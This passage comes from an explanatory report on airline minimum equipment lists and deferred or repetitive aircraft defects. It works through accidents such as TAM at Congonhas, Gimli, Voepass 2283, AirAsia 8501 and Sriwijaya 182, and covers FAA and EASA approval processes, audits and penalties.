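The error in using the list is easier to establish. The list allowed flight with a heater that did not work, but this heater was working at the wrong time. By disconnecting it, the technicians turned a fault the list did not cover into one that it did. Any airline could do the same with other equipment, since pulling the circuit breaker will disable almost any item that is stuck on.

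The Madrid accident is a good argument for at least part of the full diagnosis that the Dutch technicians' association wanted. Technicians don't need to trace every fault to its root cause, but when equipment on a parked aircraft behaves as if the aircraft were flying, they should find out what else depends on the same signal. That could take more than an hour, but at Madrid the airline had another aircraft available.

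### São Paulo: a changed landing procedure

A thrust reverser directs an engine's thrust forwards to help slow an aircraft after landing. An Air Canada vice-president told the Dryden inquiry that a faulty reverser was a good example of a minor defect for which an airline needs an MEL. He said the aircraft's certification did not depend on the reverser, but maintenance and flight staff had to follow the steps in the list, as Moshansky records.

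On 17 July 2007, a TAM Airlines Airbus A320 landed at Congonhas airport in São Paulo with the reverser on its right engine locked out. A week later, Airbus (2007) told operators that the MEL had authorised this, and that TAM's procedure followed the current master list. The crew had to move both thrust levers to idle before touchdown and then select reverse on both engines, even though only the left reverser would respond.

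The right thrust lever stayed above idle. On an A320, this kept the automatic brakes from working and the ground spoilers, panels that press the aircraft's weight onto its wheels, from opening. The aircraft left the runway at speed and hit buildings, killing everyone on board and people on the ground. According to *A320, São Paulo Congonhas Brazil, 2007*, the investigation attributed the accident to the pilots' failure to realise where the lever was.

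Losing one reverser reduced the aircraft's stopping power only a little. The greater danger was that a mistake with one lever could also disable the spoilers and the automatic brakes. If both reversers had worked, the pilots would have had no reason to treat the levers differently. In this explanation of the accident, the crew mishandled the levers, and no other equipment failed.

The approved procedure was sensible because it kept the pilot's hand movements the same as on a normal landing, but crews apparently used another method too. FlightGlobal reported that pilots who watched a video of the landing thought the crew was using only the left reverser. It described this as permitted, although the standard procedure in the A320 manual was to operate both levers. Having two methods for the same defect is risky, particularly if the crew has to remember the right one in the few seconds after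 touchdown.

An MEL can require a crew to read an (O) procedure before departure, but it cannot ensure that they follow it at the end of the flight. The more a procedure depends on memory at a busy moment, the less protection the written proviso gives. A simulator test could measure how often crews get such a procedure wrong, and regulators could then decide whether the relief was acceptable on short or wet runways.

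### Gimli: confusion over what had been authorised

*Final Report of the Board of Inquiry* (Lockwood, 1985) describes how an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel in flight and made an emergency landing at Gimli, Manitoba, on 23 July 1983. The aircraft had left Montreal with blank fuel gauges, which its MEL did not allow.

The captain checked the minimum equipment list, which clearly prohibited the flight, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 767-233 C-GAUN, Saturday 23 July 1983*. But he already had a mistaken idea of the condition in which the aircraft had been flying, and a log entry seemed to confirm it. He decided he could go if someone measured the fuel with dripsticks, the measuring sticks in the tanks, at Montreal and again at Ottawa.

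Mechanics measured the fuel, and the crew converted the volume into weight with a factor of 1.77. That is the weight of a litre of fuel in pounds, but the new 767 used kilograms. A litre weighs about 0.8 kg, so the crew believed they had roughly 2.2 times as much fuel as they did. The check at Ottawa did not reveal the error because it repeated the same conversion mistake.

This deferral was unlawful. The captain replaced a prohibition with his own proviso, and nobody had tested whether it was an adequate substitute for the gauges. A regulator reviewing the proviso in advance might have asked who would do the conversion, in which units, and who would check it independently.

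Air Canada later introduced a procedure that required pilots and mechanics to read the fuel measurements and work out the weight separately, then compare their results. The form for this also had a check for gross errors. The airline stopped using the confusing term "specific gravity" on its fuel slips and changed the wording of its MEL.

Better wording could have solved only part of the problem, because the captain had read a clear prohibition and still thought he could go. He also needed to know that neither a log entry nor the aircraft's supposed history could override the list. At Dryden, too, several people assumed that someone else had dealt with the problem. An operator can reduce this confusion by naming one person to confirm that every condition has been met and recording that person's decision where the crew can see it.

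### Voepass: the defect missing from the log

Voepass flight 2283, an ATR 72 turboprop, stalled in severe icing on its way to São Paulo on 9 August 2024. It fell in a flat spin onto a residential area in Vinhedo, and all 62 people on board died. Early coverage highlighted a deferred defect in one of the aircraft's two air-conditioning packs, which help to pressurise and heat the cabin. FlightGlobal reported that the aircraft could not fly above 17,000 feet because of the defect.

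The final report by CENIPA, Brazil's accident investigation centre, confirms the restriction. The airline had deferred repair of the pack on 5 August and had until 15 August to complete it. On the day of the accident, forecasters warned of severe icing between about 12,000 and 21,000 feet along the route. The aircraft cruised at 17,000 feet, the highest level its MEL allowed, which was near the middle of the forecast icing layer.

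The deferral therefore ruled out climbing above the ice, although an ATR might not have been able to climb above 21,000 feet in those conditions anyway. The deferral did not stop the crew from flying below the ice. CENIPA found that Voepass crews already tended to cruise higher than their aircraft could fly at the recommended speeds. None of the 39 findings in its report mentions the pack, and CENIPA states that the report does not focus on measuring how much each factor contributed. The evidence does not support saying that the deferral caused the crash.

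CENIPA counted ten inoperative items. Several were trivial, such as an observer's seat in the cockpit and some passenger seats. Others included a brake, a flight display and part of the engine ignition system. Two, the ignition fault and the first officer's windscreen wiper, were due for repair by the end of the day the aircraft crashed.

The minimum equipment list entry for the wiper prohibited departure if rain or other precipitation was forecast at the departure, destination or alternate airport from an hour before departure to an hour after landing. CENIPA found that the airline had dispatched the aircraft despite such a forecast. A wiper has nothing to do with stalling in ice, so this violation did not cause the accident in any ordinary sense. But if the airline had followed the rule, the flight would have waited for better weather, a repair or another aircraft.

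The most important defect was not on the list of deferred items. The ATR's airframe de-icing system inflates rubber boots on the wings and tail to break off ice. About 17 minutes after departure, the captain said the system had failed, then said it was already inoperative. The first officer replied that nobody had recorded the fault in the technical log, and that they would have to fly at 11,000 feet to avoid icing. The recording contains no answer from the captain. Five minutes later, the crew accepted a clearance to climb to 17,000 feet.

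Nearly an hour after that, the first officer remarked on the amount of ice and said he would turn the system on. The captain reminded him that it did not work. The stall warning sounded about a minute later. The crew had also failed to follow the procedures for the de-icing fault and for several low-speed alerts, and had spent much of the flight in personal conversation. The manufacturer's summary, ATR's *Annex 13 Report* (2026), likewise attributes the accident to a combination of the weather, the crew's departures from procedure and the condition of the aircraft.

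Because nobody had logged the de-icing fault, the airline did not apply the MEL's restrictions for it. No repair interval began, no dispatcher had to plan around the fault, and it did not count towards the total of ten. CENIPA found that Voepass had a wider culture of leaving defects out of the log, which prevented its technical staff from repairing them.

Air Ontario's pilots had used loose notes for much the same purpose 36 years earlier. They had no approved list, so any entry for essential equipment could ground the aircraft. Voepass had a list, but an entry for the de-icing system could still have prevented a flight in forecast icing. An MEL's conditions are most valuable when they are inconvenient, which is also when staff have the strongest reason not to record a defect. Stricter conditions alone may therefore not improve safety at an airline where staff avoid logging defects. A manager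 could check for this by comparing the log with alerts in the aircraft's flight data, because a system that repeatedly triggers fault warnings should also appear in the log.

### Why accidents cannot measure the risk

These accidents show several ways that a deferral, or a mistake in handling a defect, can make a flight more dangerous. A list of accidents can't establish whether aircraft with deferred defects crash more often than others, because it omits the flights with deferred defects that landed safely.

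Suppose investigators found a deferred defect on 60% of the aircraft that crashed. The meaning of this figure would depend on how many ordinary flights also carried one:

| Share of all flights with a deferred defect | Risk of a crash compared with flights without one |
|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 times as high |
| 60% | The same |
| 75% | Half as high |

The true share of crashed aircraft with a deferred defect may well be high. If aircraft carry two deferred defects on average and these are spread at random, about 86% of aircraft will have at least one. The same would be true of crashed aircraft even if deferrals had no effect on safety.

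A comparison would also have to allow for differences between airlines. An airline with too few mechanics is likely to defer more repairs, but it may also make more mistakes in the repairs it does and put more pressure on its crews, all of which could raise its accident rate. Old aircraft probably have more defects too, and may be riskier in other ways. Ignoring these differences could make deferral look more dangerous than it is. It could look safer than it is if the worst airlines leave defects out of their logs, because their aircraft would seem to have fewer defects than they do.

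Most deferrals, like those for the broken seats on the Voepass aircraft, probably make no difference to the risk of a crash, but a few may raise it considerably in particular weather or at particular airports. Combining all deferrals in one figure would hide these differences, which are the most useful information, and the total could look harmless even if some deferrals were not.

Studying one type of defect at a time, and counting errors that happen more often than crashes, would be more informative. For example, an airline could use its flight data to compare how often pilots left a thrust lever above idle when landing with one reverser locked out and with both working, on the same type of aircraft and similar runways. CENIPA made a similar comparison of speed and icing alerts on ATR flights, and found that they were more common at Voepass than at other operators. Airlines could apply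 the same method to deferrals if they matched their flight data to their maintenance records.

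## Defects that keep coming back

A repair interval limits a single deferral. The deferral ends when a mechanic signs for the repair, and if the same fault returns the next morning, the new log entry starts a new interval. Suppose an airline defers a category C item on 1 March and resets it on 11 March, the last day allowed. The fault returns on 12 March, and the airline defers the item again until 22 March. The item may have worked for only a day in three weeks, yet both deferrals were within the limit.

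An airline that records a repair, finds the fault again the next day and starts a new count also faces less scrutiny than one that extends the old count. The reporting rules for extensions do not cover a second deferral that follows a failed repair.

### Why a repair may not last

A repetitive defect is one that returns after being recorded as repaired. The cause is often an honest misdiagnosis. For example, a mechanic may replace the part the manual indicates when the fault is in the wiring behind it. Intermittent faults are particularly hard to diagnose, because equipment that fails in the cold at 35,000 feet may pass every test on a warm apron.

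A repair can also fail when the diagnosis is right, because the new part is defective or the mechanic installs it badly. Sometimes a mechanic or manager knows the fault is still there but records a repair anyway to gain time.

The paperwork may look the same in every case, showing a fault, an action and a successful test. An inspector has reason to suspect an airline of deliberately resetting the interval if it repeatedly records repairs on the last day and the faults return within a flight or two. But an airline short of spare parts may also finish many honest repairs on the last day, so the inspector would still have to ask what the mechanics did.

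### AirAsia 8501: the same fault 23 times

An AirAsia Indonesia Airbus A320 crashed into the Java Sea on 28 December 2014, killing all 162 people on board. The aircraft had a recurring fault in its rudder travel limiter, which restricts how far the rudder can move at high speed. According to The New Daily's *Crew’s actions blamed for AirAsia crash in 2014* (2015), the maintenance records showed 23 problems with the limiter in 12 months. The problems became more frequent, with pilots reporting the fault five times in November and nine in December.

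Mechanics usually responded by resetting the two computers that control the limiter, either with a button or by pulling circuit breakers. They then ran a test, which the system passed, and returned the aircraft to service. Investigators found that this followed the manufacturer's troubleshooting manual. The records for the last days before the crash show how little each repair achieved:

| Date in December 2014 | Fault | Maintenance action |
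|---|---|---|
| 19 | Reported again | Entered in the deferred defect log; a test after the day's flying found no fault, and mechanics closed the deferral |
| 21 and 24 | Reported again | – |
| 25 | Sent the aircraft back to the apron twice | Reset and test, then replacement of one computer with a unit from another aircraft |
| 26 | None reported | Borrowed computer replaced with a new spare; test satisfactory |
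| 27 | Warning appeared briefly while taxiing in | Both computers reset; test passed |

The new computer did not help because the fault, which investigators traced to a cracked solder joint, was in the limiter's own electronics. A workshop could not confirm any fault in the computer that mechanics had removed on 25 December, and the unit went back into service on 26 January, about four weeks after the crash. With a faster workshop report, the airline might have learned that it had replaced the wrong part.

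The MEL played only a small role in the accident. The deferral of 19 December lasted less than a day, and the fault returned two days later. If the airline had kept the deferral open until somebody found the cause, a category B interval would have grounded the aircraft after 22 December, but a category C interval would have let it fly until 29 December, the day after the crash. So a rule against restarting the count of days would have prevented the accident only if the interval was short.

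The aircraft was still controllable with the limiter fault. After the fourth warning of the flight, the pilots tried to reset a computer and turned off the autopilot in the process, The New Daily reported. The aircraft rolled sharply and entered a prolonged stall. Mechanics had often cleared the fault with a similar reset on the ground, where it was harmless. The crew had a reason to try it in the air because the fault kept recurring, but the investigators attributed the loss of control to what the crew did after the reset.

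### Noticing a pattern is not enough

The investigators also criticised the airline's maintenance records as "unable to identify repetitive defects and analyse their consequences". The criticism about analysis is easier to support than the one about identification, because AirAsia's reliability report for November 2014 did list the limiter under repetitive defects, with four pilot reports, one fewer than in the technical log. The report prescribed the usual test and no further action, and the airline kept treating each fault as if it were the first.

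The Los Angeles Times' *AirAsia crash probe blames faulty rudder system, pilots’ response* (2015) reports that the airline did not directly answer reporters who asked why it had never fixed the fault. The airline said it had introduced more pilot training and a system that monitors aircraft warning messages in real time.

Such monitoring should at least make the fault count more complete. Between 27 November and 27 December, the aircraft's automatic post-flight reports recorded 11 limiter faults, while pilots wrote up nine. The airline's procedures also did not require mechanics to log work they did without a pilot's entry, so some resets may have gone unrecorded. But even with more complete data, the mechanics would not have known to look at the limiter's electronics unless someone had compared the earlier repairs and asked why none had lasted.

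Line mechanics are badly placed to spot recurring defects, because they usually see one aircraft for an hour before moving on to another. Bentley (2022), writing for a training company, summarises EASA's advice and addresses the organisation that manages an airline's continuing airworthiness, whose staff can see the whole fleet's history.

### Lion Air 610: a repair that made things worse

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Over the previous three days, pilots had reported several times that speed and altitude readings were missing from the captain's display. Mechanics ran tests and cleaned connectors, but the fault returned. On 28 October, in Bali, they replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air.

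The replacement was a second-hand unit that a repair shop had calibrated wrongly, so it read about 21 degrees too high. Investigators could not confirm that the mechanic had tested it successfully after fitting it. The repair replaced a nuisance fault with one that triggered a false stall warning and caused the aircraft's MCAS software to push the nose down repeatedly.

The crew of the next flight, from Bali to Jakarta, kept control by switching off the electric trim, the motors that the software was using. In the log, the captain reported that speed and altitude readings disagreed and that a warning light had come on for the system that adjusts how heavy the controls feel. He did not mention the stall warning or the trim. The mechanics in Jakarta therefore worked on the faults he had described, flushing air lines and cleaning a connector. The repairs passed ground tests, but the aircraft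 crashed on its next flight.

Lion Air's problem was repeated repair rather than an MEL deferral. Counting the repeats might have shown the airline that the speed and altitude fault needed a specialist, but it would have helped less with the false stall warning, which was a new defect with some of the old symptoms. The mechanics needed a full account of the previous flight, including what the crew had done to keep control.

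### Sriwijaya 182: a deferral closed too soon

A Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737-500 crashed near Jakarta on 9 January 2021, killing all 62 people on board. Pilots had reported problems with its autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers for them, more than 60 times since 2013.

On 3 January, a pilot reported that the autothrottle did not work. An engineer cleaned an electrical connector, and the system passed its built-in test. It failed again the next day. After another repair attempt failed, the engineer deferred the defect under the MEL. On 5 January, an engineer cleaned the switches that pilots use to select take-off and go-around thrust. The system passed its test again, and the airline closed the deferral.

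Four days later, as the aircraft climbed, the autothrottle pulled the left lever back while the right one stayed where it was. The right engine then produced far more thrust than the left, and the aircraft rolled left. The pilots did not notice in time. Investigators concluded that friction or binding in the mechanical linkage had probably kept the right lever from moving. For years, maintenance crews had concentrated on the electrical side of the system, which the tests covered, and had missed the mechanical problem.

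Keeping the autothrottle deferred and switched off would probably have been safer than the apparent repair. The pilots would have set the thrust by hand, and the autothrottle could not have moved one lever without the other. Closing the deferral removed the placard and the restrictions but left the fault in place. A failed repair can therefore restart the count and also lead crews to stop taking the precautions that made the broken item tolerable.

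| Flight | Recurring fault | Usual repair | Role of the MEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirAsia 8501, 2014 | Rudder travel limiter | Computer resets | Deferred for part of one day |
| Lion Air 610, 2018 | Speed and altitude readings | Tests, cleaning, then a new sensor | None; repeated repairs |
| Sriwijaya Air 182, 2021 | Autothrottle | Cleaning connectors and switches | Deferred for a day, then closed |

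### When does a fault count as repetitive?

In Canada, a defect is recurring if the same failure mode occurs three times on one aircraft within 15 flights of a previous repair. The airline must then tell its mechanics that the defect is recurring, and the next repair must take account of the methods that have already failed. The rule is meant to stop mechanics from making the same unsuccessful repair again. It does not ground the aircraft or limit the time allowed.

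The AirAsia aircraft offers a test of this definition, although Canadian rules did not apply to it. It had averaged about six flights a day since it entered service, so 15 flights took about two and a half days. Pilots reported the limiter fault on 20, 22 and 24 November. If the definition requires three reports, each within 15 flights of the previous repair, the fault probably met it on 24 November, more than a month before the crash. If it requires three returns within 15 flights of the same repair, the fault may have met it only on 27 December, or not at all.

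How soon repeated faults reach a threshold also depends on what counts as "the same failure mode". The 23 limiter faults produced three different warning messages: 11 for the first channel, three for the second and nine for the whole system. An airline that counted each message separately would have taken longer to reach any threshold, even though all three messages concerned the same equipment.

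A short window also misses slower patterns. On an aircraft flying six times a day, a fault that returned 16 flights after every repair would come back about 135 times a year without ever falling inside the Canadian window. For an airliner that makes two long flights a day, 15 flights take more than a week. A second limit, such as a maximum number of repeats in three months, would catch faults that return slowly, but it would also cause more false alarms.

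### Europe's attempt to deal with the problem

EU rules do not clearly define a repetitive defect, as EASA acknowledged in an October 2025 assessment of the subject. EASA drew on accident reports, occurrence data, an industry survey and an exercise in which experts tried to reach a consensus. The lack of a definition weakens some of this evidence. If one airline counts a fault as repetitive after it returns twice and another after it returns five times, their reports do not measure the same thing. An airline that never looks for repeats will appear to have none.

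EASA proposed actions under the title "Inadequate Management of Repetitive Defects" and invited comments on them until 27 March 2026. EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-12 (B)* (2025), a much larger revision of the rules on keeping aircraft airworthy, included draft guidance on aircraft defects.

EASA amended its existing guidance to these rules in 2026. *ED Decision 2026/002/R* (2026) concerns electric, hybrid and other unconventional aircraft. The next amendment, *ED Decision 2026/005/R* (2026), deals with airworthiness reviews, imported aircraft and occurrence reporting. Neither has repetitive defects among its stated subjects.

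A definition would help only if airlines record their defects, because a defect missing from the log cannot count towards any threshold. EASA's *2025 Ramp Inspection data* (2026), which covers checks of parked aircraft between flights, lists 990 findings in the middle of three severity grades for how operators reported and repaired defects. In 604 cases, inspectors saw no evidence that the operator had identified or was monitoring a significant defect. In another 221, the operator knew of a defect but had not reported or assessed it. Together these make up 83% of the findings, though they do not show how common the problem is among all flights.

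A rule on repeat defects may discourage pilots from reporting them if it is too strict. If a returning fault resumed its old repair interval instead of starting a new one, an airline would gain nothing by deliberately resetting the interval. But even when a mechanic had honestly misdiagnosed the fault, the aircraft could be grounded as soon as a pilot reported it again, which would give the pilot a reason not to report it. The practices at Air Ontario and Voepass suggest that some pilots would leave it out of the log. The Canadian approach is less likely to discourage reporting, because a third report leads to a better diagnosis and does not automatically ground the aircraft.

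### What recurrence does to the time limit

Repetitive defects also undermine the calculation behind some repair intervals. In the earlier worked example, an item that failed once in 10,000 flight hours could stay broken for up to 200 flight hours. The limit is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so an item that fails ten times as often may be out of action for only a tenth as long:

| Actual failure rate | Time limit in flight hours | Days at 14 flight hours a day | Longest standard interval that fits |
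|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 200 | 14.3 | Category C (10 days) |
| Twice as high | 100 | 7.1 | Category B (3 days) |
| Five times as high | 40 | 2.9 | None |
| Ten times as high | 20 | 1.4 | None |

At ten times the assumed rate, even three days is too long. The manufacturer would have to write a shorter limit into a category A entry or remove the item from the list.

In practice the manufacturer may never see a reason to do so, because the calculation uses the fleet average. Suppose that on one aircraft in a hundred the fault recurs ten times as often as assumed, and on the others it recurs at the assumed rate. The fleet's failure rate rises by only 9%, and the limit falls from 200 flight hours to about 183. A ten-day interval, or 140 flight hours, still appears safe.

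On the one bad aircraft, however, the item fails once every 1,000 flight hours and then stays broken for up to 140 hours. That aircraft could spend about 14% of its flying time without the item, and its average risk of catastrophe would be about seven times the design target. An airline can find such an aircraft by counting each aircraft's faults separately, which is why the Canadian definition refers to "a particular aircraft".

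The calculation also assumes that repairs work. If the autothrottle on the Sriwijaya aircraft was still faulty after 5 January, the time from then until the crash should have counted as time with the item inoperative, and the aircraft was flying without the precautions that a deferral would have required.

### The danger of hindsight

On 5 January 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused emergency exit) blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Everyone on board survived. A pressurisation warning light had come on three times in the previous month, on 7 December, 3 January and 4 January. The airline had stopped using the aircraft for long flights over water so that the plane could reach an airport quickly if the light came on again.

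The three warnings concerned the automatic pressure controller and were not signs of a leaking door. Investigators traced the accident to four missing bolts that should have held the door plug in place, a defect that repairing the controller would not have fixed. Boeing workers had removed the plug at the factory so that some rivets could be repaired, then put it back without the bolts.

Repetitive defects seem to be common, which would make coincidences like this likely. In June 2025, after an Air India Boeing 787 crashed at Ahmedabad, India's aviation regulator inspected operations at major airports including Delhi and Mumbai. It reported many cases of the same defect reappearing several times on an aircraft, and blamed ineffective monitoring and inadequate repairs.

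An investigator therefore needs to show how the old fault contributed to the accident. On the AirAsia flight, the pilots were responding to the recurring warning when they lost control. On the Sriwijaya flight, the autothrottle itself produced the uneven thrust. In the Alaska accident, the only connection was that the warning light and the missing panel both related to cabin pressure.

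## Who approves the lists, and what audits and penalties have found

Before an airline in the United States can lawfully defer a defect, the FAA must approve the master list for the aircraft type, and an FAA inspector responsible for the airline must approve the airline's own MEL. Inspectors then check whether the airline follows its MEL. If it does not, the FAA can propose a fine or withdraw permission to use the MEL.

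### How an item gets onto the master list

The manufacturer proposes items for the master list, and a Flight Operations Evaluation Board reviews them. An FAA specialist chairs the board, which usually has five to seven members. Hessburg (2001), in *Minimum Equipment Lists (MEL) Part 2*, explains that each large aircraft type normally has one list, so the list for the Boeing 747 covers every variant and all optional equipment. Like EASA, the board must consider what would happen if the next critical component in the system failed.

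For equipment added after the type's original certification, the FAA wants 16 kinds of information with each request, and it may reject a request with a weak justification. Among other things, the applicant must explain:

- what the item does, and which rules require it to work
- how its loss would affect the flight, the crew's workload and the aircraft's capability in an emergency
- what would take over its function, and which further failure would be most critical
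- whether the request conflicts with the flight manual or an airworthiness directive
- which (M) and (O) procedures the operator would use.

None of the 16 is a failure rate or a calculated probability, though the FAA can ask for anything else it needs.

An airline can sometimes get relief for added equipment from its local FAA office instead. The master list must already include that kind of item, such as an autopilot or a passenger seat. The local office may not consider a request that the FAA's evaluation specialists have already refused, or if the inspector thinks the relief would create a hazard. The first restriction keeps an airline from taking a rejected request to a more lenient inspector, which would bring back the uneven terms of the 1950s.

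### From the master list to the airline's MEL

The principal operations inspector, who oversees the airline's flight operations for the FAA, approves its MEL after consulting colleagues who specialise in maintenance and avionics. The airline submits its draft with an equipment list for each aircraft model, its training material, the manuals the draft refers to, and its MEL management programme. If the submission is complete, the full review normally takes up to 90 days.

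The inspectors compare the airline's repair intervals and the number of each item required for dispatch with the master list. They check that the provisos are specific and that the airline has written out every (M) and (O) procedure. They also check who may defer a defect and what training those people receive. If an item is listed as "awaiting parts", the airline must be able to confirm a valid order with a firm delivery date, so that the label isn't used for parts nobody has ordered.

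Once satisfied, the principal operations inspector signs the MEL, and the airline receives a formal authorisation to use it.

After a mandatory change to the master list, an airline has 90 days to submit a revised MEL, and the inspectors have another 90 to review it. A stricter condition could take about six months to reach crews, although the FAA can set a shorter deadline when it removes an item. Defects that are already open may stay on their old terms until someone repairs them.

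The FAA used to have a web-based system for checking whether approved MELs matched the current master lists. *Withdrawal Of Aviation Safety Inspector Requirements And Procedures* (2015) announced that FAA inspectors no longer had to use it. An airline's MEL must still have a process for picking up changes, but the airline is responsible for that process.

### The European chain

| Step | United States | European Union |
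|---|---|---|
| Proposing the master list | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
| Approving the master list | FAA, after review by the evaluation board | EASA, under the rules on aircraft design |
| Writing the operator's MEL | Operator | Operator |
| Approving the operator's MEL | The operator's principal operations inspector | The authority that oversees the operator |

The European steps look similar, but design law covers the master list and operating law covers the operator's MEL. This division caused an argument when EASA revised its specifications for master lists. In EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2018-08* (2020), the French air transport federation FNAM complained that the agency had named only manufacturers as affected, although every change to a master list eventually changes operators' MELs. EASA replied that the specifications were mainly for design organisations and encouraged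 operators to take their needs to the manufacturers.

An American airline has a more direct route, because it can ask the chair of the evaluation board to change the master list. The same route would help the small operators FNAM was worried about, some of which fly aircraft whose manufacturer no longer exists. FNAM gave the example of a small aircraft's broken co-pilot seat, which the operator has to repair within ten days even if nobody makes the part. It said such repairs often took longer than the interval allowed, which stopped the operators from flying. EASA considered the matter outside the scope of the revision.

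### Manufacturers take over the drafting

Under the traditional American process, the FAA took the manufacturer's material, produced the master list and published it. The FAA's *New Master Minimum Equipment List Publication Process* (2024) announced a voluntary alternative, the manufacturer-managed evaluation board, in which the manufacturer writes the list, puts it on its own website and distributes it. After a trial, the FAA made the alternative a standing procedure in January 2026. In May it issued the *Supplement to N 8900.707, New Master Minimum Equipment List Publication Process* (2026), which revises the wording of the approval page. The FAA restricts the text to its own network.

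The FAA keeps control through an approval page, which carries its signature and a link to the list on the manufacturer's site. A list without a signed page is not valid. According to the FAA's *Original Equipment Manufacturer (OEM) Managed Flight Operations Evaluation Board (FOEB)* (2026), the agency still decides whether to permit each item. If the manufacturer does not make a change the FAA wants, the FAA may revise the list and publish it directly.

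The FAA also now requires manufacturers to let anyone follow its link to the list without a password or an account. In 2024, manufacturers could require readers to create a free account.

Supporters mainly argue that the new process is faster. Broderick reports in *FAA Lauds New, OEM-Centric MMEL Process* that the old process often caused bottlenecks, and that manufacturers had produced eight lists under the new one and were working on three more. The FAA told its inspectors that manufacturers would gain more control over when a list came out. It also says all stakeholders have received the process well, but its August 2026 notice gives no figures for time saved or errors in the lists.

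Manufacturers have a commercial interest in generous terms, because airlines want aircraft that can keep flying with faults. Whoever writes the first draft also has some influence over the result, because a reviewer may notice a dangerous permission more easily than a missing proviso. But manufacturers already supplied the content under the old process, so their influence has probably grown less than the new name suggests.

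Control over timing worries me less for new permissions than for withdrawn ones. 

A manufacturer has good commercial reasons to publish new relief quickly, but fewer to publish a restriction that will ground its customers' aircraft. The FAA can deal with this by publishing the change itself, as long as it acts promptly.

The last phase, which the FAA expects in 2027, should let manufacturers use any layout that contains the required elements. Airlines could then use lists that match the manufacturer's other manuals. Mechanics who work on several makes of aircraft may find the different layouts confusing.

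### What auditors found at American Airlines

In February 2008, someone sent the government ten allegations about maintenance at American Airlines, including that deferrals had risen and that the airline was abusing its MEL. The US Department of Transportation (DOT) Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, investigated both the allegations and the FAA's response to them. It published its findings in *FAA's Oversight of American Airlines' Maintenance Programs* (2010).

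The auditors confirmed the increase in deferrals:

| Period | Average open deferrals per day | Per aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 298 | 0.42 |
| January to May 2008 | 394 | 0.60 |
| November 2009 | 254 | 0.42 |

The total rose by 32% between 2004 and 2008, but the number per aircraft rose more, by about 43%, because the fleet shrank. These figures are far below the two or three per aircraft that one pilot reported in 2026, but the pilot also counted nonessential items and missing parts.

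The auditors wanted the FAA to find out which parts airlines were deferring and why, since a pattern could point to a fault across the fleet or to an airline short of money. The FAA's local office had tracked the number of deferrals but had not analysed the parts involved or the reasons. The auditors did not treat the increase itself as proof of greater danger.

It had also neglected to inspect the airline's MEL programme. The FAA required an inspection every five years, but almost seven had passed before inspectors completed one in May 2008. Two months earlier, the principal maintenance inspector had told senior managers that the complainant had supplied no data to support the claim of MEL abuse, so the office did not look into it. The FAA then sent a separate team to review the office's work. The team spent a weekend reading the office's files, did no work at the airline, and left out four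 of the ten allegations, including the one about the MEL.

Since January 2007, American had reported at least 13 cases of its own improper MEL use to the FAA. In one case, it deferred a navigation component that was not on the list. The FAA can waive the penalty when an airline reports a violation and fixes its cause. This gives airlines a reason to report violations, but it also means that fines reflect only part of the misuse.

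The FAA replied that it had already identified most of the problems through its own oversight, including the high number of deferrals, and had proposed about $4.4 million in penalties over American's maintenance in the previous two years. The auditors answered that the FAA had acted only after they briefed its officials. American said it had improved its system for monitoring maintenance and hired nine more auditors. By then its deferrals per aircraft had returned to their 2004 level.

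A later audit suggests that the FAA's weaknesses lasted. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks Effective Oversight Controls* (2021) concluded that the FAA could not properly determine whether American was identifying and reducing its maintenance risks. According to FLYING's *DOT Report*, the auditors found that American had flown unairworthy aircraft, once with a broken emergency slide, and that FAA inspectors lacked training and tools. These findings concern maintenance in general and do not show how often American misused its MEL.

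### The penalty cases

The table lists four cases involving inoperative equipment and, for scale, a recent one involving an unapproved part. The conduct described in each case is what the FAA alleged. The last column shows the proposed penalty divided by the number of flights.

| Operator and aircraft | Alleged conduct | Flights | Proposed penalty | Per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, MD-83, December 2007 | Two deferrals under the wrong provisions | 54 | $4.1 million | $75,900 |
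| American, another MD-83, December 2007 | Correct diagnosis, wrong entry | 4 | $325,000 | $81,250 |
| American, MD-82, April 2008 | Faulty computer deferred as an autothrottle fault | 10 | $625,000 | $62,500 |
| Southern Airways Express, Cessna Caravan, April 2025 | Flights with a malfunctioning autopilot | 29 | $263,750 | $9,100 |
| Flight school, Cessna 172 | Unapproved temperature gauge | About 280 | $2.39 million | $8,500 |

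AviationPros' *FAA Seeks Penalties Against American Airlines for Deferred Maintenance, Other Violations* describes the first two cases. On 11 and 12 December 2007, the first MD-83 made eight flights in airspace it should not have entered with its autopilot fault. An FAA inspector discovered the improper deferral and told the airline, which flew the aircraft ten more times before fixing it on 17 December.

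Four days later, the autopilot on the same aircraft disconnected during a landing. Technicians deferred the autopilot repair without checking for the actual fault, which was in a radio altimeter, a device that measures height above the ground. The aircraft made another 36 passenger flights by the end of the month. The FAA justified the size of the penalty by saying American knew the aircraft needed repairs and chose to defer them.

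The MD-82 case may have been more dangerous for the crews, because the wrong entry hid a fault they might have had to deal with. Mechanics diagnosed a fault in one of the aircraft's two air data computers, and the MEL did not allow them to defer it. According to CAPA's *FAA proposes civil penalties totaling $787,500 against American Airlines*, they recorded the autothrottles as inoperative instead, and the pilots on the next ten flights believed that both computers worked.

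American disputed the $4.1 million penalty, and the case was still open in December 2009. After American's parent company entered bankruptcy, the FAA filed claims for up to $162.4 million over alleged violations at American and its regional affiliate. Skift's *Federal safety regulators looking to fine American Airlines $162 million* reported that many of the investigations had not been public until then. CBS News' *American Airlines settles safety claims for $24.9M* and AIN (2013) reported that the FAA settled in 2013 for $24.9 million, about 15% of the maximum it had claimed, and cited the airline's efforts to resolve its maintenance problems. Neither outlet states whether the settlement covered the deferral cases, so it is unclear what American finally paid for them.

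Only the proposed penalties are known for the two cases announced in 2026, because both are recent. In July, the FAA (2026) gave Southern Airways Express 30 days to respond to its notice. It is unclear from the announcement whether the airline had deferred the autopilot defect or flown with it without a deferral. In October, *Flight School Faces $2.4M Fine Over Temperature Gauge* (Ryan, 2026) reported the flight school case, which did not involve a deferral. Both penalties are much smaller per flight than American's, perhaps because the operators are smaller and the FAA did not publicly accuse them, as it did American, of knowingly putting off repairs.

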